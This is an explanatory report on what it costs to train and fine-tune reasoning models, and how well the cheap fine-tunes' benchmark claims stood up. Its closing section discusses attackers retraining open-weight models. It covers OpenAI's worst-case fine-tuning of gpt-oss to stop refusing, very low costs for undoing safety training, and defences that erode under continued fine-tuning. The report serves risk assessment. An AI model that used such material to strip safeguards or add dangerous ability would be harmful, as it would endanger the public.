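| Sky-T1 | 152 | 2.5 million | $5 million | 16,000 |
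| s1 | 6.9 | 2.5 million | $5 million | 360,000 |

Even $5 million leaves out some of the work behind the model that Sky-T1 and s1 started from. Both used the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had fine-tuned on more than a million examples and then improved with reinforcement learning. Alibaba did not give a cost for this work. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the equivalent stages took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost around $440,000 to rent for that time.

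The estimate also covers only one successful pretraining run. Across the Olmo 3 project, pretraining took 3.2 times as many GPU-hours in total as the final runs alone. If Alibaba's work followed the same pattern, Qwen2.5-32B would have cost about $16 million, although the company could have spread the cost of experiments over the seven model sizes in the series.

### Cheaper and more expensive base models

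Base models vary in cost even more than fine-tunes do. Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's training would cost about $62 million.

A 32-billion-weight model now costs less to train than the Qwen estimate suggests. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3 Think, a model of that size, at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s. The base model accounts for about 47 of those days, or $2.3 million. Ai2 used less than a third as many tokens as Alibaba. In the team's maths tests, its base model came close to Qwen2.5-32B, scoring 61.9 against 64.7, but it was further behind in coding, at 39.7 against 48.3. Ai2 released the data and code, so repeating the base training should cost close to $2.3 million. Developing the model cost much more, because the team first worked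 out its recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

An individual can afford to train a small base model. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model of about 2 billion weights, trained on RTX 5090 gaming cards and built to rival one of Alibaba's smaller models from 2024. Training took 22,514 GPU-hours in two phases and cost $6,891, or about 31 cents per GPU-hour. The paper's full title gives the cost as "within $5090", which would cover the second phase, at about $5,050, but not both phases.

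### DeepSeek's two prices

DeepSeek priced both the base model and the later training of R1. In September 2025, it published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in the journal Nature, with a table of training costs in the supplement. R1 started from V3-Base, which is V3 before any fine-tuning. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours. This produced an intermediate model called R1-Zero. It then spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating fine-tuning data, and trained R1 on 512 H800s for about 80 hours:

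(512 × 198) + 5,000 + (512 × 80) = 147,336 GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $294,672, which matches DeepSeek's published total of $294,000. The supplement also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would add only $16,000 if it meant four full days.

The base model cost far more. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining and the extension to longer texts cost $5.566 million. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reconstructs the pretraining part from the reported speed. DeepSeek needed 3.7 days on 2,048 H800s for each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours. Turning the base into R1 cost $294,000, which is 5 percent of the combined $5.86 million. DeepSeek used 19 GPU-hours on the base for each GPU-hour it spent on that second stage, a far lower ratio than for any of the four low-cost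 fine-tunes.

Some news coverage left out the cost of the base model. The headline of CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presents the cost of the second stage as the cost of the whole model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

Like the price of V3, the price of R1 excludes research. DeepSeek tested its method for R1 on a model with 30 billion weights, using A100s, and the cost table doesn't include those trials. The supplement also describes failed attempts with two smaller models and with two other training methods, but doesn't list their cost.

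In *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared the $6 million figure to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They wrote that DeepSeek had spent several months of staff and GPU time on a single innovation, a way to reduce the memory V3 needs when it generates text. They were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

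The criticism is right about what the $6 million leaves out, but it applies more to how the public read the figure than to DeepSeek's report. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* originally called the cited numbers "not yet true". A later correction explained that this referred mostly to the public reaction, because DeepSeek had said explicitly that the costs were incomplete.

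The $500 million is not the cost of V3 either. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek shared its processors with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and that the two companies also used them for trading and for serving models to users. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up 9.6 to 22.6 percent of research computing budgets. If the same shares held at DeepSeek, the computing for developing V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek may have been more economical than those companies, so the true figure could well be lower.

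### Whether the base belongs in the price

Someone who downloads Qwen2.5-32B pays none of the $5 million. Alibaba has already spent that money, and another download doesn't add to it. The base model's cost therefore doesn't belong in the cost of repeating s1, or in the cost of developing a new fine-tune, as long as the team can start from public weights.

The cost of the base model does belong in comparisons between companies. Headlines that presented s1 as a $50 competitor to OpenAI compared the cost of the last step in building s1 with the cost of every step in building OpenAI's model, including the base, which OpenAI had to pay for itself. A fair comparison would either add about $5 million to the cost of s1 or count only what OpenAI spent on teaching an existing model to reason, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

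The cost of the base also matters to anyone who can't find a suitable one. If developers stopped releasing weights, people could keep fine-tuning the models already released, but those would gradually fall behind. A newcomer who wanted a more capable base would have to train it. Going by Olmo 3, training a model with 32 billion weights would cost at least $2.3 million and require the engineering skill to keep a thousand GPUs working together for weeks.

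A long enough search for a training recipe can cost more than the base model, at least when the model is small. The same formula gives a training cost of about $1 million for a model with 7 billion weights and 18 trillion training tokens, such as the one Guha and colleagues used for OpenThoughts. Their experiments cost an estimated $1.35 million.

### What the base already knows

Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that 1,000 examples were enough for s1 because Qwen2.5-32B had probably seen large amounts of reasoning during pretraining. In their view, the model could already reason, and their fine-tuning "just activates" that ability. The base model already solved 84.0 percent of MATH500, a set of competition problems easier than the AIME, and fine-tuning raised this to 92.6 percent. On the 2024 AIME, the score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent.

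The s1 paper presents this as a hypothesis, and training a single base model can't confirm it. One result complicates it slightly. When the base model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was used, it still scored below s1. If the base model could already reason as well as s1, it didn't do so often enough for the right answer to be the most common.

Developers of base models provide some support for the hypothesis. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base's pretraining data contained a significant volume of reasoning traces. It also found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages in that data, and said V3-Base may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. Ettinger and colleagues added reasoning traces and instructions late in Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for fine-tuning. That stage, which also covered maths, code and general knowledge, took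 about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000. A team that fine-tunes such a model for a few hundred dollars benefits from reasoning data that someone else paid to prepare and train on.

Some low-cost fine-tunes may look effective because they help the base model recall test answers it saw in pretraining. Most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their pretraining data, which may contain the test problems. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when it does, training a model with meaningless rewards can raise its score as much as training it with correct ones.

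### The same recipe on different bases

The best evidence on how much the base model matters comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples generated with R1. It used nearly the same recipe for each, apart from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the 2024 AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench.

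| Base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Base models fine-tuned on identical data scored between 28.9 and 72.6 percent on the AIME. Size explains most of the difference among the smaller models, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specifically for maths, beat the slightly larger Llama model on the AIME and did slightly worse in coding. Above 14 billion weights, a larger base brought little improvement in maths.

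Even the smallest model beat GPT-4o on the AIME, where GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the problems. But its base came from Alibaba's maths series, and in coding it scored only about half of GPT-4o's 32.9 percent. Fine-tuning gave it impressive skill in the subject its base already specialised in and much less elsewhere, so the AIME result doesn't show that a weak base matters little.

Reinforcement learning depended even more on the base model. When DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on a 32-billion-weight model and two larger ones.

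Another DeepSeek experiment suggests that small size was not the only problem. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which then scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own Instruct version. DeepSeek chose this base because Alibaba released it before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data should not have contained traces from such models. A base model may therefore not need such traces in its training data, but solid training in maths probably helps.

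More data can partly make up for a smaller base. OpenThinker3-7B, trained on 1.2 million examples, did about as well on the 2024 AIME as DeepSeek's 14-billion-weight model. But OpenThinker3-7B's final dataset and final run cost an estimated $81,500, while the s1 run, on a much larger base, cost about $20.

Fine-tuning seems to improve reasoning more easily than factual knowledge. DeepSeek tested V3 and R1, which share the same base model. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 39.2 percent for V3. Its lead was much smaller on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where it scored 30.1 percent to V3's 24.9. On a Chinese version of that test, R1 did worse than V3, scoring 63.7 percent to 68.0. DeepSeek was training R1 mainly to reason, so these results don't prove that fine-tuning can't teach facts. But they suggest that reasoning traces from other subjects can't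 be relied on to teach a model about a subject missing from its pretraining data.

A headline figure therefore applies to a recipe used on a particular base model. Someone could repeat the s1 run on another model of similar size for about $20, but the result would depend on how much maths that model had already learned. Teaching a skill the base model lacks would cost closer to what was spent on OpenThinker3-7B's final dataset and training, or on the $74,000 stage of Olmo 3's base training. The developer would first have to find enough suitable text to train on.

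## Whether the cheap models matched what was claimed

All four teams compared their fine-tune with a commercial OpenAI model, and the headline figures drew attention largely because the cheap model seemed to match the expensive one. In the table, o1-preview is the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. MATH500 and AIME test maths, and GPQA Diamond tests science.

| Fine-tune | Compared with | Measure | Fine-tune's result | Commercial model's result |
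|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | Blind comparisons won | 90 | 89 |
| Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT | Points from GPT-4 on 80 questions | 638 | 693 |
| Sky-T1 | o1-preview | MATH500 | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| Sky-T1 | o1-preview | AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Sky-T1 | o1-preview | GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 75.2% |
| s1 | o1-preview | MATH500 | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| s1 | o1-preview | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 44.6% |
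| s1 | o1-preview | GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 73.3% |

### The chatbots of 2023

Alpaca's result came from its five student authors, who compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. With only 179 comparisons, chance can move the win rate by about 7 points either way, so the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 58 percent. The questions were also fairly easy, and LMSYS pointed out that good chatbots can answer them well, which makes it hard for people to see a difference. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noted that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher, citing its answer that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania.

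In a larger test soon afterwards, several of the same researchers compared models with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023, *AlpacaFarm*). Human annotators preferred the model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples 40.7 percent of the time, so it came fairly close to its teacher but did not match it. Annotators agreed on only 66 percent of pairs. Random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50 percent, so the real gap was probably wider.

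For Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories and score the answers out of 10. Vicuna's total score was 92 percent of ChatGPT's, and LMSYS put "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of its announcement. The asterisk referred to a note that described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

A ratio of such scores is hard to interpret. LLaMA-13B, Vicuna's base model, often fails to follow instructions at all, yet it scored 513 points, 74 percent of ChatGPT's total. GPT-4 always graded models in pairs, and a model's score also depended on the other model in the pair. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 points next to ChatGPT to 704 next to Alpaca, presumably for the same answers.

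The Vicuna team then studied GPT-4 as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). When they showed it pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time. On ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings, or 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. Overall, though, GPT-4 agreed with human judges over 80 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, so it was a reasonable measure of which answers people like.

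MMLU tests whether a model's answers are correct, using multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Vicuna-13B scored 52.1 percent, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 70.0. Guessing would give 25 percent, so Vicuna's margin over guessing was 60 percent of GPT-3.5's.

### Style and ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of training transfers ability. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, including the LLaMA models behind Alpaca and Vicuna, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from the website that LMSYS had used. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

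The results were very different on tests with fixed answers. On MMLU, factual questions and programming problems, the models trained on this broad mixture did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT output didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The researchers also measured how closely the models copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13 percent of the time and the imitation model 81 percent, almost as often as ChatGPT itself on a second attempt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent for the base model to 98 percent for the imitation model. In one example, the imitation model explained a technical method in the same layout as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

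The study used simple training methods and small base models, so it can't rule out that a better training method would have worked better. But it is strong evidence against treating a preference score as a measure of ability, and the claims about Alpaca and Vicuna had little other support.

### Sky-T1 and s1 against o1-preview

The 2025 teams used questions with known answers, so a confident tone could not raise the score. Their claims were also more specific. NovaSky wrote that Sky-T1 performed on par with o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding benchmarks. In its published results, this was true for maths and for medium and hard coding problems, but o1-preview led by 18 points on GPQA Diamond, or about 36 of the 198 questions.

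Even Sky-T1's parity with o1-preview in maths depends on whose measurements one uses. NovaSky put o1-preview at 40.0 percent on the 2024 AIME and 81.4 percent on MATH500. Muennighoff and colleagues listed it at 44.6 and 85.5, which would place Sky-T1 slightly behind on both. NovaSky also reported that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base model both teams used, solved 16.7 percent of the AIME problems, while Muennighoff and colleagues reported 26.7 percent. With the higher baseline, Sky-T1's gain on the AIME would shrink from 27 points to 17.

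The s1 results use a technique called budget forcing. When the model tries to finish its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and inserts the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. Without budget forcing, s1 solved 50.0 percent of the 2024 AIME. The paper's appendix gives results for inserting "Wait" once, twice and four times. Four insertions gave the highest AIME score, 56.7 percent, but two gave the highest scores on the other tests. None of the three settings produced all the scores in the main comparison, so the s1 row there appears to combine the best result for each test.

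Muennighoff and colleagues described s1 as competitive with o1-preview, but their table shows it well behind the full o1, which solved 74.4 percent of the AIME problems and 77.3 percent of GPQA Diamond. Headlines about a $50 rival to OpenAI usually didn't distinguish between the two OpenAI models.

### How much 30 questions can show

One problem on the 2024 AIME is worth 3.3 points, which was Sky-T1's whole lead over o1-preview in NovaSky's table. A standard formula gives the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions:

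standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For s1's 56.7 percent on 30 problems, that is 9 points. The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 39 to 74 percent. o1-preview's score is well inside that range, and the full o1's is right at its edge.

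On the larger tests, the same calculation gives s1 a range of 91 to 95 percent on MATH500 and 53 to 66 percent on GPQA Diamond. o1-preview scored below the first range and above the second. This is much firmer evidence than the AIME result alone that s1 was better at competition maths and worse at science.

The s1 paper includes confidence intervals too, but only for comparisons between versions of s1. The team drew 10,000 random samples of the test questions, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculated the difference between two versions each time. The version trained on all 59,000 examples solved one more AIME problem than s1. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse than s1 to 20 points better.

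Scores also change when the same model takes the same test again. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's choices among likely next words. AIME scores varied by up to 15 points. Moving one small model between computer clusters changed its average by up to 8 points. The researchers recommended at least ten runs on small tests.

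Muennighoff and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next word, which should remove the randomness, but identical settings still produced different scores. Tiny rounding differences sometimes changed one word after thousands of identical ones, and the model then reached a different answer.

### Re-tests of the reasoning models

OpenThoughts, a rival project, published the first independent check of s1 within weeks. Its *OpenThinker 32B* lists scores for s1 and its successor s1.1, which the s1 team trained on new traces from DeepSeek-R1. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* explains that the testers averaged five runs on the AIME, allowed some randomness in the answers and did not use budget forcing. The table compares their results with the s1 team's own scores without budget forcing.

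| Model and test | s1 team | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|
| s1, AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 36.0 |
| s1, MATH500 | 92.6 | 84.8 |
| s1, GPQA Diamond | 56.6 | 50.5 |
| s1.1, AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
| s1.1, MATH500 | 94.4 | 89.0 |
| s1.1, GPQA Diamond | 60.6 | 60.1 |

The original s1 scored considerably lower than announced on all three tests. The testers were promoting their own model, but they gave s1.1 a higher AIME score than its developers had, so bias probably doesn't explain the gap. Their settings may have suited s1 badly.

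The 2025 AIME was a cleaner test because it took place after the s1 paper came out, and no training data could have contained its problems. The s1 team reported that s1 fell from 15 correct answers on the 2024 exam to 8 on the 2025 exam, while s1.1 fell only from 17 to 15. Budget forcing raised s1's 2025 score to 11. DeepSeek-R1 also lost about 10 percentage points, so the 2025 exam was probably harder, but s1 lost more than twice as many.

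Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison, testing each model ten times on each AIME exam and three times on the other tests shown here. They did not test Sky-T1 or the 32-billion-weight s1, but they included a 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 and other fine-tunes of the same base model. Minerva contains university-level quantitative science and maths problems, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems.

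| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| s1.1-7B | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 | 39.1 | 51.9 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 | 37.9 | 55.6 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 | 33.9 | 46.9 |

Training on 1,000 traces improved every score, including on the new AIME. Gains were less reliable for many small models trained with reinforcement learning. Open-RS's developers, for instance, had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several maths tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over its base model.

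There is therefore good evidence that the criticism of the 2023 chatbots doesn't apply to the 2025 fine-tunes. The s1 team reported that training on s1's data raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 8 correct answers to 15. The re-test casts doubt on the size of that gain, but it didn't include the base model, so it can't show how much of the gain would remain under the same settings. The evidence for s1.1 is better, because the controlled test of its smaller version included the base model. Training on a thousand examples can make a model better at maths, though the gain reported for the first release of s1 was probably too large.

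Testing has since become more careful. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small maths model, averages 32 attempts at each problem and treats scores with overlapping error ranges as ties. Its seven test sets include competitions from 2026. The developers also grade each answer under strict and lenient formatting rules, which helps separate better maths from neater presentation.

### Why narrow gains cost less than broad ones

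Gudibande and colleagues compared narrow and broad training on the same base models. For the narrow training, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers modeled on ten examples. This raised the 13-billion-weight model's score on Natural Questions, a test of such facts, from 20 to 27 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad mixture instead lowered the base model's score to 15.

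At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier for ChatGPT, the narrow dataset probably cost a few dollars to generate, while 150 million tokens of broad conversation would have cost about $300. Part of the difference in scores may come from format, since the test requires short answers, and training on the narrow examples made these more likely while training on chatty ones made them less likely.

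Improving a model broadly is expensive because the model has to learn many separate things. Learning the capital of Tanzania doesn't help it learn the capital of Peru, and neither fact helps with organic chemistry. Gudibande and colleagues argued that broadly matching ChatGPT from a weak base model would take a dataset much closer in size to the one used for pretraining. Even 1 percent of LLaMA's trillion tokens is 10 billion, which would cost $20,000 at the same price.

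A narrow gain needs far less data if, as the s1 team suggested, the examples only activate what the base model has already learned. The s1 training questions were also similar to the test questions. Muennighoff and colleagues took 384 of their 1,000 questions from past AIME exams, the MATH collection that MATH500 belongs to, and GPQA questions outside the test set. This was legitimate because they removed overlaps with the tests, but it resembles practising on past papers.

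The limits are visible in the science scores. The table uses the figures listed by the s1 team for models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Fine-tune | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tune | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

DeepSeek used 800 times as many examples as the s1 team and scored 23 points higher in maths, but only about 6 points higher in science. R1, which supplied DeepSeek's examples and has a much larger base model, reached 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond. The most likely explanation is that these questions require knowledge that Qwen2.5-32B doesn't have. People who wanted a better score could later download gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with fewer weights than s1, for which OpenAI reported 71.5 percent.

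Narrow training can help in other subjects. Only 18 of the s1 questions were about computer science, yet replacing Gemini's traces with R1's raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 40.9 to 65.5 percent in the OpenThoughts re-test. Habits such as checking a result or trying a second approach are useful in both math and programming. OpenThinker-32B, trained on 114,000 examples with about 400 times the GPU time of the s1 run, scored only 3 points higher than s1.1 in coding and 1 to 4 points higher on the other tests. Most of what could transfer with little training had apparently done so after the first thousand examples.

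Spending more on the same subjects can reduce performance on other tests. OpenThinker2-7B did far better than OpenThinker-7B on both AIME exams but worse on Minerva, where it scored slightly below its base model. Its developers had not reported Minerva results. Its successor, which Guha and colleagues trained on 1.2 million examples, more than doubled its base model's average across 12 tests. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, it scored 10.2 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for the base model.

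*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (May 2026) found that a model trained on a teacher model's reasoning about MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, chose the right answer more often than its base model but made more errors in its individual steps. One AI judge, working without the correct answers, found mistakes in 46.2 percent of the trained model's steps, compared with 28.8 percent for the base. Human reviewers found a gap of about 13 percentage points. On another medical exam, MedMCQA, the training did not improve accuracy. Exam scores depend only on the final choice, so they don't reflect errors that would matter to a person following the steps.

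## What an attacker would have to pay

A few developers and research groups have retrained open-weight models as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous the models could become. The budgets they assume range from a single GPU to more than a million dollars, largely because they imagine attackers with different goals.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed the largest attacker budget. Before the company released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in the dangerous parts of biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they considered an attacker who had technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data and "7 figures USD in GPU hours", but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

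The seven-figure sum is an assumption about the attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues give neither GPU-hours nor a price in their description of the training runs, so an outsider can't tell how much of such a budget they used. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, about 72,000 times what the s1 run took. The same sum would cover three runs of the $294,000 stage in which DeepSeek turned its base model into R1.

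Some of what OpenAI used has no market price. The researchers used the company's own training software and internal datasets, including those behind its Deep Research product. They noted that building some of the biology data probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

They relied mainly on reinforcement learning. For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and had it use a web browser while it reasoned. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They also trained the model to stop refusing.

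Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. Most of the improvement came because the model no longer refused questions and could use the browser, so the specialist data seems to have contributed less. On OpenAI's four internal tests, the retrained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

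After the cybersecurity training, the score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried the method behind s1 and Bespoke-Stratos, fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and saw no improvement.

That failure matters to anyone reasoning from the headline figures. A thousand traces helped Qwen2.5-32B with maths, but gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning before its release. Most of its failures in the cybersecurity tests were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. A cheap fine-tune may therefore add less to a recent base model than to the models of early 2025, although the recent model also starts from a higher level.

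Repeated attempts can partly replace training. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. They considered this feasible for well-resourced attackers working offline, but thought it would probably deter anyone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that the retrained models did not reach the company's "High" level in either subject. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but few attackers could have matched its training software. The researchers acknowledged that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that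 further pretraining on biology might have achieved more. They also tested a model from mid-2025, and attackers can now start from stronger ones.

### Smaller budgets and the cost of defences

Other tests of this kind are harder to price. Thinking Machines, an AI company, fine-tuned its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the altered models gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models do. It states no budget. It also describes no attempt to train new abilities into the models, so the test covers only the removal of refusals, which costs far less than adding ability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a price of under 20 cents for undoing a model's safety training.

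Researchers who design defences usually assume a poor attacker. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes that developers lock a small, safety-critical part of a model's weights and leave the rest open. The attacker in the paper has a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which costs $2 to $6 an hour, or $48 to $144 a day. The paper excludes attackers who bypass or retrain the locked part, on the grounds that this would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but an attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined could afford it.

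*A Few Steps Further* (2026) makes this objection to defences in general. The developer fixes the defence before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. The study measures the attacker's budget in training steps and finds that the six defences it tests tend to erode as training continues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a similar result, that the best methods for making a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial training. The low-cost s1 run had 315 steps, so a run of several hundred steps need not be expensive.

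Keeping the knowledge out from the start appears to work better. In an experiment cited in the same document, developers filtered hazardous biology texts out of the pretraining data, and the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models with defences added after pretraining. Weaker filtering may do little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction.

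Reversing filtering can also take little compute. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that predict sequences of amino acids instead of words. The two smallest, with 8 and 35 million weights, recovered the filtered ability with less than 0.04 exaFLOPs of training, or 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second would do that in under 100 seconds. These models are tiny compared with a chatbot, so the figure is a poor guide to how much compute the same recovery would take in a large language model.

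Defences of this kind can only make an attack more expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at best hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Whether the fine-tuning is onerous enough depends on what the rest of the attack costs.

### Which costs an attacker escapes

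Attackers pay nothing for the base model, published data or a published recipe. They can also skip the public demos and ablations for reviewers that respectable teams pay for, and ignore the terms that led Databricks to use human writers. Testing is cheaper too, because they only need to know whether the model does the one thing they want.

Teacher output may cost an attacker more than it cost the university teams. A commercial model may refuse to write the examples, and its provider can close the attacker's account. An open-weight teacher avoids both problems, but it can be expensive. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench*, a page comparing model prices, lists the open-weight Kimi K3 at $18 per million tokens. That figure appears to add the input and output prices together, since the page also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $18, and that model cost $3 for input and $15 for output. Kimi K3's output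 therefore probably costs somewhat less than $18, but still several times the $3.75 that Google charges for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The attacker also needs questions in the right subject and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. For example, for one new test in its biology study, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write down laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. After quality checks, 52 protocols remained, with three questions on each. Writing those 156 questions would cost $15,600 at $50 an hour and two hours per question, the time assumed earlier for Stanford's examination problems. OpenAI then had 12 experts take the test to compare the models with people.

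An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs and skilled labour. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and they see the danger as coming from highly motivated actors. Adding an ability takes considerably more skill than removing safeguards. It also takes judgement about why a run went wrong, which published recipes seldom explain.

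Secrecy could raise almost every expense. A university team can ask for help from the people who wrote a recipe, accept donated computing and advertise for an expert. An attacker who can't do these things has to work more slowly or pay more for the few people willing to help. An attacker who wanted to avoid rental companies altogether would have to buy the hardware. An H100 sold for $25,000 in early 2025, so the eight GPUs in one machine would cost $200,000, far more than most of the fine-tunes discussed so far.

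### Prices in late 2026

GPU prices have changed since the 2025 teams announced their models. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while GPUs for immediate rental sold out. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026, updated in November), a guide published by the rental marketplace Akash, puts most rates between $2 and $7 an hour and cites a median of about $3.39. Amazon's prepaid blocks cost $5.97 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated in October 2026).

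In the three bills below, a GPU-hour costs $2 in the low case and $6 in the high case. Labour costs $50 an hour in the low case, as in the earlier estimates, and $100 in the high case, to allow for scarce skills and secrecy. All three bills assume a base model of about 32 billion weights.

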